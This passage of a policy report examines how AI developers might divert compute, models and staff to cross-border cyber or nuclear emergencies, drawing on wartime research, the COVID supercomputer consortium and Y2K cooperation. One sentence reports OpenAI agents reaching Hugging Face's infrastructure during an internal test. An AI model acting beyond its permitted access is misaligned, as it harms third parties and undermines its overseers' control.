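# International cooperation when an emergency diverts AI development

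## What it means to divert AI development to an emergency

Diverting AI development means moving an AI developer's compute, models or staff from planned research to emergency response. An AI developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Compute is the processing capacity developers use to train or run their models. A government could ask for a diversion, or order one where its law allows, after a cyberattack that spreads across countries or a nuclear accident or explosion. The victims may live far from the developer, so diversion is a matter of international cooperation as well as domestic emergency planning.

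In a hypothetical case, malicious software locks the patient records of hospitals in Canada, Kenya and Poland on a Monday. By evening, water utilities in two of those countries have lost control of their pumps. The national cyber agencies have copies of the code but too few analysts to reverse-engineer it. On Tuesday, the three governments ask two AI developers in California for a model without the usual restrictions on hacking, enough computing capacity to check the software of every water utility at once, and engineers who can join the response teams. But the developers are using most of their chips to train a new model, and their best security people are busy testing it. Neither the governments nor the developers know whether the US government has to approve the help, or which country should get it first.

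Smaller versions of these events have happened. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported a series of cyberattacks on US water systems in August 2026, with groups linked to Iran suspected. In November, a cyber incident took down the servers of Monadnock Community Hospital in the US, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November*.

A resource is diverted when it leaves planned research and goes to an emergency. Much of what developers did in 2026 meets only one of these conditions. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a halt to research that sent nothing to an outside emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes an arranged service that supplies the company's models to the alliance's staff for defence, but OpenAI does not present it as coming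 at the expense of research.

### Cause, tool and casualty

AI can cause an emergency, help people respond to it, or be among the things that it knocks out.

The most obvious cause of such an emergency is an attacker with an AI tool. In Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, the US security company CrowdStrike says that a group allegedly working for Chinese intelligence has used one since mid-October to break into several government agencies and companies. AI systems can also do damage that nobody ordered. Exame's *E se a IA sair do controle?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July 2026.

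AI can also cause trouble less directly, by finding old flaws in software faster than the owners can repair them. The number of vulnerabilities discovered worldwide in 2026 was on track to roughly double the record total of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). This may have contributed to the outages of mid-November, when Microsoft email, US flights and the banking services of JPMorgan Chase failed within days of each other, though nobody has established a common cause. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, denied that the country was under cyberattack and blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems. According to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner attributed the patching itself to AI, because so many flaws now come to light that companies and agencies feel pressure to fix them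 all at once. The details partly support him. The flight stoppage began during the replacement of routers, but IBTimes UK also reports that Microsoft traced its own failure to a hidden software defect exposed by a change in network traffic.

As a tool, AI mostly speeds up work that human specialists direct. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. Its researchers tested the findings on real systems, the manufacturer released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. This account comes from OpenAI, but outsiders can check the manufacturer's published fixes.

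AI is itself harmed in an emergency when its data centres lose power, cooling or network connections, or when attackers break into the developer. The examples from November were only mild. Microsoft's outage affected its AI assistant Copilot, Amazon's cloud business had trouble with logins and connections in Virginia, and Anthropic reported elevated errors in its models. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider a much worse case, in which the major AI providers fail simultaneously and the failure spreads to banking, healthcare and food distribution. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reported in August on a proposal driven by similar worries. The US would protect AI models and data centres as critical infrastructure, the legal class of systems whose failure endangers the public,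 such as power, water, hospitals and payments.

AI can fill more than one of these roles at once. In 2026 researchers using an OpenAI model found a severe flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and when the flaw became public in October, governments around the world took sites offline. AI had set off the rush, and it could also be used to repair the sites, or to attack them by anyone who could work out the flaw from the published fix. In the invented case, one company could fill all three roles if the attackers had used its model, the hospitals wanted the same model for their defence, and its data centre drew power from a grid under attack. Responders would then need to know whether the model was safe to give access to damaged systems, and they would want a second developer on call in case the first went offline.

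### What a developer can move, and how fast

An emergency mostly calls for running existing AI models rather than training new ones, because responders need answers the same day and a new model would probably arrive too late. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer requests. One copy needs far fewer chips than a training run, and a developer can run many copies at once.

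Nobody seems to have timed a diversion in public, so any schedule is an inference from how the systems work.

| Resource | Possible within hours or a few days | Likely to take weeks or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for running models | Putting responders ahead of other users | Adding new chips or a data centre that meets secrecy rules |
| Compute for training | Stopping a run and saving its progress | Refitting a large cluster to serve many outside users |
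| Models | Lifting restrictions for a user whom the developer has already vetted | Vetting new users, retraining a model for unfamiliar equipment, installing it on a foreign government's machines |
| Specialist staff | Remote advice and analysis of malicious code | Security clearances, and learning a utility's equipment well enough to change it |

Compute for running models is the easiest to divert, because the developer already uses it to serve customers and can change whose requests come first. Other customers then get slower service. The amounts diverted may be large. OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in a month, an average of about 115,000 a second, including both users' input and the models' output. Training chips are harder to reuse. Halting a training run loses little finished work, because developers save its progress at intervals, but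 a cluster built for training may lack the connections and access controls needed to serve thousands of outside users.

Switching a defender to a less restricted AI model can take minutes, but the application for access can take much longer. OpenCode, a company that makes a coding tool, came under attack for 48 hours in October and used the leading AI models to defend itself until their safety filters blocked further help. Before the attack, it had applied to OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders stronger or less restricted models than the public gets. Its acceptance arrived by chance while the attack was under way. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece, uses the episode to argue for an emergency route to access. This is one anecdote from advocates, so it proves little about typical waiting times.

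Staffing may be the tightest constraint. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, told NBC News that response firms were turning away most organisations that approached them and prioritising clients with existing contracts, Hindustan Times reports. An AI developer could lend people, but understanding AI models is a different skill from understanding industrial equipment such as water pumps. Much of this equipment has to run for decades, and its operators cannot easily shut it down for repairs. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October, therefore works through firms that already protect such equipment. Exame lists Dragos and Rockwell Automation among them. The program offers these firms models, engineering support and threat research.

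### Who would take part

The developer decides what its models may do and for whom, but often does not own the chips it uses. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out data centres to developers and thousands of other customers. A request made only to the developer may therefore leave out the firm that controls the hardware, or conflict with that firm's promises to others.

Government cyber agencies usually issue warnings and advise the operators of damaged systems. They include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's ENISA. Their power over companies varies. Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for reports of software flaws that opened in July, mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity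 vulnerability coordination* (2026). AI security institutes are newer public bodies that test what advanced models can do. Britain's institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and in April 2026 published an evaluation of its performance in simulated attacks. Such an institute could advise a government on which model suits an emergency task and how far to trust it.

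The United Nations can bring together states that have no other channel for discussing this subject. It has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it generally cannot override the will of sovereign states on technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked organisation in Vienna, inspects nuclear material and passes on notices of nuclear accidents. Its measurements and contacts would be useful in a nuclear emergency, but it has no authority over AI companies.

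### Why borders matter

Most AI developers and compute are in the US and China. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the two countries as far ahead of everyone else, and cite a June 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research group, that places the majority of AI supercomputers in the US, with China second. They put investment at $98 billion for China in 2025 and $110 billion for the US. These figures are already dated, and they aren't directly comparable because only the US figure is limited to private money. The ranking is still clear enough for emergency planning, so a government outside these two countries will probably have to ask for the strongest help from a foreign company that is subject to another government's laws.

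Victims can be anywhere people use the same software. A flaw in PHP took government sites offline in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands, The Straits Times reported, and Singapore, Japan, the EU and a platform affiliated with China's industry ministry issued warnings.

So far the AI companies themselves have largely chosen whom to help first. When Anthropic released Mythos in the spring of 2026, it limited access to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations it did not name. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned in June that most governments and central banks could come to depend on US firms for their cybersecurity. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that American operators of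 essential services would be helped first, followed by other countries.

Access has widened since Chatham House wrote. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reported a pledge to Ukraine of more than $1 billion in subsidised tools and resources, and OpenAI now lists ENISA and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland among its users. These are mostly US allies or partners. Chatham House's warning that siding with the US or China does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis still holds for middle powers (states with some influence but no leading AI developers of their own). Rivalry makes this worse. If CrowdStrike is right about who was behind the autumn hacking campaign, the attacker was one of the two states that could send the most help.

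### How close the events of 2026 came

No full case of diversion had come to light by early December 2026. The PHP emergency is the closest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a post of 21 October, says the company spent two months leading a coalition to deal with the two flaws. Calif, a small security firm, had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, independently reported both. PHP's maintainers led the fixes. KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* quotes OpenAI as saying that it and partners such as the network company Cloudflare supplied research, technical support and coordination.

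OpenAI and its partners brought in the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners before the public knew about the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Then details leaked on a hacker forum, and the PHP Foundation released its fix a day early. Britain had 32 government services offline at one point, a minister told the House of Lords, as reported in LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. British experts were working closely with OpenAI, according to a government spokeswoman quoted in The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, called it a cyber emergency, but an analysis cited by Adam and Volz (2026) in *What is PHP?* found no confirmed successful attacks by the afternoon after the release.

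A developer's model and staff thus worked on an international emergency, with several governments involved. It is unclear whether this diverted any resources from planned research. The work was part of an existing OpenAI programme for open-source security, and Help Net Security's account of the response does not mention any displaced training runs or researchers moved from other projects.

The rest of the year's record consists of appeals, rehearsals and plans. In August, more than 100 companies signed a letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that developers were preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. On 25 November, the US government announced a reorganisation of its cyber teams (White House, 2026, *President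 Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*). The plan includes more than 400 further hires at CISA and joint testing of advanced models with technology companies, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. A week later, the administration said it was bringing AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and infrastructure operators together to strengthen defences. This effort was preparatory, and the administration denied any immediate and widespread threat in the same statement, which The Blaze's *'Critical'* (2026) quotes.

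The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none occurred. Developers rarely publish how they divide chips and staff between projects, and a government that requested a diversion during an attack would have good reasons to keep the request secret. Estimates of how a diversion would go must rely on earlier mobilisations of science and industry, the partial cases of 2026, and laws and plans not yet tested in this kind of emergency.

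## How research and computing were redirected in past emergencies

Two earlier mobilisations resemble a diversion of AI development. During the Second World War, the US government moved many of the country's best scientists onto military problems. In 2020, the owners of some of the world's largest supercomputers lent them to researchers studying COVID-19. Both cases are well documented, although much of the evidence comes from people who ran the programmes and had an interest in how others would remember them.

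During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to do research for the armed forces. People who want a crash programme usually invoke the Manhattan Project, the effort to build the atomic bomb. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) argues that OSRD is sometimes the better comparison, because it worked on dozens of problems at once for many different users. A large cyber emergency would be more like OSRD's situation, because hospitals, water utilities and banks would each need something different in the same week.

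### How the wartime office chose its work

The National Defense Research Committee began as a proposal from scientists. On 12 June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, took the plan to President Roosevelt, who approved it. The committee formally began on 27 June with eight members, no other staff and money from the president's discretionary budget. It decided almost at once to pay others for research instead of doing its own, a radical step when the US government funded little outside research except in agriculture. It started more than 200 contracts in its first year.

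In June 1941, Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to take over the National Defense Research Committee's work and add medicine and engineering development. Vannevar Bush ran it, and Congress now supplied the money. The budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946, OSRD had spent over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 prices) on more than 2,500 contracts.

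Ideas for weapons and equipment could come from OSRD's own specialists, the armed forces or an allied government. A specialist section turned each idea into a short proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, but anyone with an urgent request could take it straight to him for immediate approval. In medical research, laboratories sent in the proposals themselves, outside committees gave each one a letter grade, and Bush approved the winners.

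Vannevar Bush directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) during the Second World War. His first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because the bomb had a better chance of being ready in time. When nobody knew which method would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. In May 1942 it was backing five ways of producing material for a bomb, and by the following spring it had dropped one.

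The committee also surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 about their staff, equipment and current research to find out who could do the work. The list it compiled became known as "the Bible". OSRD then favoured the institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. By October 1941, OSRD's research had already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. A special office handled requests to keep contractors' employees out of the draft.

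This preference for speed concentrated the money in a few institutions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received about 23% of OSRD's research spending and the California Institute of Technology about 17%, while the ten largest industrial contractors together received 12.5%. The committee's leaders expected criticism for this but went ahead.

### Who paid, and who owned the inventions

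Contractors usually started work after receiving a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. OSRD could review a project within a week. Its contracts typically ran about six months, with an informal understanding that it would extend them if the work went well. Each contract specified the problem and a date for the final report, and the researchers chose the method. OSRD paid direct research costs plus overhead, at rates of 50% for universities and 100% for firms.

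Patent ownership caused more trouble than money. Under the committee's first contract terms, the government alone would decide who owned any patents, and several companies refused to sign. Irvin Stewart, in a 1948 history of OSRD quoted by Gross and Sampat, thought the companies had a point. The government was asking them to "take their best men off their own problems" and then accept whatever rights it chose to leave them. Much of the work built on knowledge the companies had paid for themselves. A firm could even lose the use of its own invention while a competitor received a licence.

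After long negotiations, the committee offered companies the first right to patent what they invented. The government received a permanent, free licence for military and defence purposes, but failed to get one for all government uses. The government was still presumed to own inventions where it had supplied much of the equipment and staff, as in the big university laboratories, and in medical research, where patenting was already unpopular. Contracts for nuclear research first favoured contractors, but OSRD converted them to terms that favoured the government once a bomb looked possible. An AI developer that agreed to similar terms at the start of an emergency might worry about a similar change later.

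### What Britain contributed

Cooperation with Britain began in the autumn of 1940, more than a year before the US entered the war. Sir Henry Tizard led a mission that brought British data, blueprints and prototypes to the US in exchange for American ones. The most valuable item was the cavity magnetron, a device that generates microwaves strong enough for compact, precise radar.

On 10 November, researchers started work at a new radar laboratory at MIT, several months before the university had a final contract. By January they were testing radar sets on the roofs. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people, and by 1945 the US military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar. British and American researchers continued to work closely together. Each country opened an office in the other's capital, a British liaison officer worked at the laboratory, and the laboratory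 ran a branch in Britain. Security restrictions and competing priorities sometimes hindered this cooperation, but both governments wanted to defend Britain as much as they wanted to defeat Germany and Japan.

A laboratory at Oxford University had purified penicillin but could not make enough for human tests, and British drug companies were too stretched by the war to take it on. Howard Florey, one of the laboratory's leaders, went to the US for help in 1941. The medical committee of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development called meetings with Merck, Pfizer and two other reluctant firms. It showed them evidence that the drug worked, passed information between them and negotiated waivers from competition law so that they could cooperate. The firms paid for their own work. After the drug succeeded in trials, the War Production Board, another US agency, recruited 20 companies to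 make it on a large scale.

Treating one patient took about one million units of penicillin. Firms made about 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for 40 people, and nearly 650 billion a month in June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

OSRD also paid for research on making penicillin artificially, in case the natural method failed. Some scientists promised results within months, but the work proved much harder, partly because the British and American teams did not share enough information. Some manufacturers may have delayed building plants for natural penicillin because they feared a synthetic version would make them worthless. Funding several methods is sensible when it is unclear which will work, but it can discourage investment in any one of them.

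The malaria programme shows that a search for something new can take too long to help in an emergency. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals. This work helped produce chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war but came too late to help soldiers. The military instead used atabrine, which was already on the market before the war, so researchers had only to establish that it was safe and effective. The equivalent in an AI emergency would be testing whether an existing model can do an unfamiliar job.

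### What remained after the war

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was set up as a temporary agency. While Congress spent five years debating Vannevar Bush's plans for peacetime science, other agencies took over OSRD's work. The Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health medical research, and the armed forces weapons research.

The effects of OSRD funding lasted much longer than the agency. The funding had produced nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents. Using data on these inventions, Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, find that the programme set off the growth of technology clusters across the US, with more high-tech businesses and jobs, and that these effects persisted until at least the 1970s. Emergency research can therefore have lasting benefits, but a government that picks one AI developer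 because it can start immediately may also be giving that company an advantage for decades.

*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the two emergencies and lists disruption to other research as one of four main trade-offs. The others are who sets priorities, how widely to spread the money and who gets the patents.

### Lending supercomputers during the pandemic

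The second case redirected computers more than people. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial cloud systems. In *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe how it worked. They helped run it, so their criticisms are probably more reliable than their praise.

IBM took the idea to the White House on 17 March 2020. President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March, researchers submitted the first proposal two days later, and the first project began on 26 March. The members had no time for formal legal agreements, so they agreed to a simple statement that they would provide computers and expertise for free, at their own risk, without liability to one another and without trying to influence or restrict each other.

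The consortium's founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA and the US Department of Energy, which ran the two most powerful supercomputers in the world at the time. Within months the consortium had 43 members. Its computing capacity grew from about 300 to over 600 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), and its systems included more than 50,000 graphics processors, chips that developers also use for AI.

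Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reported that foreign members also joined, including Japan's Fugaku, which had just become the world's fastest supercomputer. Computing centres in Britain, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland took part, and the consortium worked with separate European and Australian programmes. The scheme was voluntary and fairly open, but one national government controlled entry, because the White House science office vetted all requests to join.

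Researchers applied through a single website. Scientific reviewers judged each proposal's likely benefit for the pandemic response, whether its method would work, how much computing it needed, whether it needed a supercomputer at all, and whether the team knew how to use one. A second group, from the organisations that owned the machines, matched each successful project to a suitable computer. The owner then had to approve the users and give them access. This was the only stage that required signed agreements, and it typically took only a day or two, though the organisers had expected it to be slow.

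By the end of 2021, the consortium had reviewed over 200 proposals and supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other outputs. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three already approved drug compounds that worked against live coronavirus in the laboratory, and two of these went into clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University simulated airflow through a ventilator so that doctors could share it between patients with different lungs, and applied for emergency authorisation. Another team forecast demand for hospital beds in California counties.

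Brase and colleagues still call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". The projects closest to patients were less successful than those in basic science and drug discovery. Medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, rules on patient data limited what they could use, and the consortium had weak links to hospitals and emergency agencies. The consortium also had no agreements to protect commercial secrets, so it accepted only work that researchers could publish openly. This restriction probably kept out useful private research on treatments.

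The consortium never set up a shared system for recording how much computing each project used. The 600 petaflops therefore measure what the members' machines could do, and the published totals don't show how much of this capacity went to COVID-19 or what other work had to wait. In November 2020 the consortium entered a second phase, as the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020) reported. It began to favour projects that could have an effect within six months, and its organisers began to consider how to avoid improvising again.

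### The reserve that the US planned

In October 2021 the US government's National Science and Technology Council published a plan for a permanent version, *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. The reserve could call on computing power, software, data and experts in a national crisis. Supporters compared it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines commit aircraft for the military to use in an emergency.

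The plan addressed several of the consortium's weaknesses. Agencies and companies would agree terms in advance, including how the government would reimburse them, and would practise together. In a crisis, the reserve would choose projects, allocate computers and work with the agencies leading the wider response.

Progress since then has been slow. NITRD, the US government's coordinating programme for computing research, set up a pilot office with members from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. In 2024 the reserve still lacked the formal policies and procedures it needed, according to IDA, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. On 21 August that year, officials worked through two imagined crises in an exercise described in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After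 Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024). The latest activity NITRD lists is a workshop in March 2025. NITRD still describes the pilot office as an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid access, which suggests that the reserve is more a plan than a stock of computers ready for use.

### When countries keep supplies for themselves

Sharing was relatively easy for the consortium, because lending a supercomputer to a foreign scientist did not leave anyone at home without a mask or a vaccine. Governments were less willing to share when their own citizens faced shortages. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports, mainly of medical supplies, because of the pandemic. In March 2021, Italy used new EU rules to block a shipment of about 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine to Australia.

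India's restrictions did more damage. The Serum Institute of India was making the same vaccine, developed in Britain by Oxford University and AstraZeneca, and was a main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines with poorer countries. COVAX expected up to 90 million doses from the institute in March and April 2021, but infections were rising fast in India and the government kept most of the supply at home. The institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November.

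The institute itself depended on foreign supplies. In April its chief executive publicly asked the US to release raw materials, which American manufacturers could claim first under the US Defense Production Act. Later that month the US redirected some of its own order of vaccine-making supplies to India. Joint production therefore had bottlenecks in at least two countries, and only one of them eased quickly.

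AI is easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because a developer can give a model to a second country without taking it away from the first. But the chips that run the model can serve only so many users at once, and the engineers who know how to use it on a damaged system can help only so many places. If the attack in the invented case also hit American hospitals, the US government could want to keep both the compute and the engineers at home. Canada, Kenya and Poland would then be in much the same position as the countries that waited for vaccines from COVAX, except that they could lose access to a model in minutes.

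### Applying these cases to AI developers

Wartime contractors knew who the enemy was, and the US government paid for the work and was its main customer. Many scientists had friends or relatives in the armed forces. Even so, several companies refused the first patent terms they were offered. An AI developer in a cyber emergency might have customers in all the affected countries and no reliable information about who was responsible for the attack. Appeals to patriotism would also work less well when the victims were foreign.

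Contributing could also set AI developers back more. OSRD relied heavily on universities, which did not have to sell products against each other. The leading AI developers compete for customers, and a government would want the same chips and specialists that they need for their next models. A company that stopped training for a month could fall behind a rival that carried on. This is a reason to ask several developers to contribute at once, in proportion to what they have, unless only one has the right model for the job.

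The consortium is also not evidence that AI developers would provide large amounts of compute for free. Its members volunteered machine time, but no published record shows that they gave up important commercial work to do it. More recently, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google were partners in the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing and data (CDO Magazine, 2024). The programme selected 35 projects in its first round, but this was outside any emergency, so it is weak evidence of what the same companies would do if a government needed a large share of their chips for weeks. The government would probably have to pay for that, as the proposed reserve would have done.

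Some wartime arrangements would transfer quite well. A letter of intent could let a developer start work immediately and settle the price later. The terms could let the government use any repair or defensive tool that came out of the work, while the company kept its models and training methods. Companies might also need permission to divide the work between them, as the penicillin manufacturers did, because competition law can make rivals wary of coordinating.

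The malaria programme protected trade secrets by letting companies submit compounds for testing in confidence, and over 100 firms and institutions contributed. The arrangement was controversial because Bush wanted the programme to share more of the results, but it obtained information that companies might otherwise have withheld. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to report how attackers had misused their models, or to let a government test an unreleased model.

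Both cases are also strong reasons to place technical staff alongside the people they are supposed to help. Military testers misused some of OSRD's devices or drew the wrong conclusions from their tests, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field with them. The consortium had no such presence in hospitals, and its patient-related projects suffered. A developer would risk repeating that mistake if it gave a water utility access to a powerful model but provided nobody to work with the utility's engineers.

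The consortium moved quickly largely because it used an existing system. Before the pandemic, the National Science Foundation's application service was handling nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year, and its staff adapted it within days. Wilkinson and colleagues studied past crises and similarly concluded that governments coordinated best when they could build on existing institutions and expertise. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is a trusted access programme, which staff could adapt in the same way by adding the emergency route that OpenCode lacked.

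## How countries worked together in past technical emergencies

The US government controlled both the wartime research office and entry to the supercomputer consortium. No single government was in charge in four other emergencies: the year 2000 computer problem, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the defence of Ukraine's networks from 2022. None of them diverted AI development, but in each one countries had to find out what was wrong, get help from private firms and decide who would receive it first, as Canada, Kenya and Poland would in the invented case.

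### The year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. Banks, power companies, hospitals and armed forces all used such programs and had the same deadline for fixing them, January 1, 2000.

Most countries started work on the Y2K computer problem late. In January 1998, fewer than ten developing countries had a national programme for it. That December, the United Nations and the World Bank brought together officials from more than 120 countries, who asked for a small central body. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington two months later. The World Bank funded it and a UN working group sponsored it, but it was never officially part of either organisation. In its final report (2000), the center wrote that this loose connection gave it official standing without the delays that a more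 formal status might have caused.

The Center gathered information from national coordinators in over 170 countries, sent out a bulletin about every ten days and helped organise 45 regional conferences. Countries could then learn from others which equipment was likely to fail, instead of testing everything themselves. The Center did not repair computers. Private firms did most of the repairs and spent an estimated $200 billion on them. Developing and emerging economies received just over $100 million in direct aid and $169 million in World Bank loans.

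Time zones provided an early warning on the night itself because New Zealand entered 2000 about 17 hours before the US east coast. *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* (1999) describes a plan to post each country's condition online in a standard format. By 4 January, 142 countries had reported. *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that coordinators discussed problems as small as a broken temperature gauge at an aluminium facility in Venezuela.

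There was also a plan for worse outcomes. Government Executive (1999) reported that the World Bank and the UN Development Programme would help countries diagnose failures, and the UN's humanitarian office would coordinate donations of food and clothing. Nobody needed this help, so although Y2K is good evidence that countries can share information before a known deadline, it is weak evidence about how they would share scarce experts during a crisis.

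### Guarding against a false nuclear alarm

*The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation on Information Infrastructure* (Bosch, 2017) reports that civilian cooperation on Y2K continued despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir. Military cooperation between the US and Russia was more fragile.

The date change could cause a faulty sensor or computer to report an attack that wasn't happening, and leaders would have only 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Neither government expected it to launch a missile. In 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway had looked like an American nuclear missile on Russian radar. President Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack, according to *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

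In September 1998, Presidents Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to build a permanent joint warning centre in Russia. It could not be ready in time, so the US proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs. Russia had accepted by February 1999 (Garamone, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, 1999). A month later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and Russia withdrew from the project. The two defence ministers did not sign a new agreement until 13 September, after considerable American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000).

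The centre cost $4.5 million. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two US military translators, who watched American warning data together and could call Moscow on a dedicated line. The two countries had agreed to share seven facts about any launch, including its time, starting point and direction. Russia refused to contribute its own electronic warning data, possibly because it wanted to hide how far its system had decayed. The crews saw three short-range Russian missiles fired into Chechnya, but no unexpected launches.

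The United States and Russia signed an agreement for a permanent missile warning centre in June 2000 (White House, *Memorandum of Agreement*, 2000). They then disagreed about cost sharing and liability, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists taxes as an obstacle and says the centre had still not been built during the Obama administration. Similar disputes could delay an AI developer that wanted to send engineers to a foreign water utility, for example over who would pay if the engineers damaged the pumps.

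### Whether the Y2K work was necessary

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and experts disagree about why. The US Senate's Y2K committee found that most documented problems in the US were "minor, localized, and short-lived", and that fewer occurred abroad than predicted (U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000).

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent on Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious failures. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of Y2K failures to happen during 1999. No critical failures were reported that year, so Quiggin thinks the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures. For most systems, he would have waited for a fault and then fixed it. But anyone who recommended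 this risked blame or a lawsuit if something broke, while nobody was likely to be punished for spending too much.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, takes the opposite view. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 2000 as a test, the reactor shut down. Engineers found and corrected thousands of other errors before the deadline, but some they missed did harm. Software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas thinks late starters escaped harm because others had already paid for the tools and made suppliers correct their products. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents.

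Neither man was neutral, since Thomas had led the international Y2K business of the consultancy Deloitte and Quiggin had argued before 2000 that the fears were exaggerated. The hospital errors show that the danger was real, but Italy's experience suggests that many organisations could have spent less. Even the Center's director said that experts may have overestimated the risk to infrastructure "by a little bit", according to the US government's International Information Programs (2000).

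A government that diverted an AI developer's staff to prevent an attack would have the same difficulty proving the work was worthwhile. It could at least record what happened to similar systems that received no help.

### Lending dollars in the financial crisis

In 2007, many European banks owned assets priced in dollars and borrowed dollars from other banks to pay for them. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds with investments linked to American mortgages. Banks became afraid to lend to each other, and banks outside the United States began to run short of dollars.

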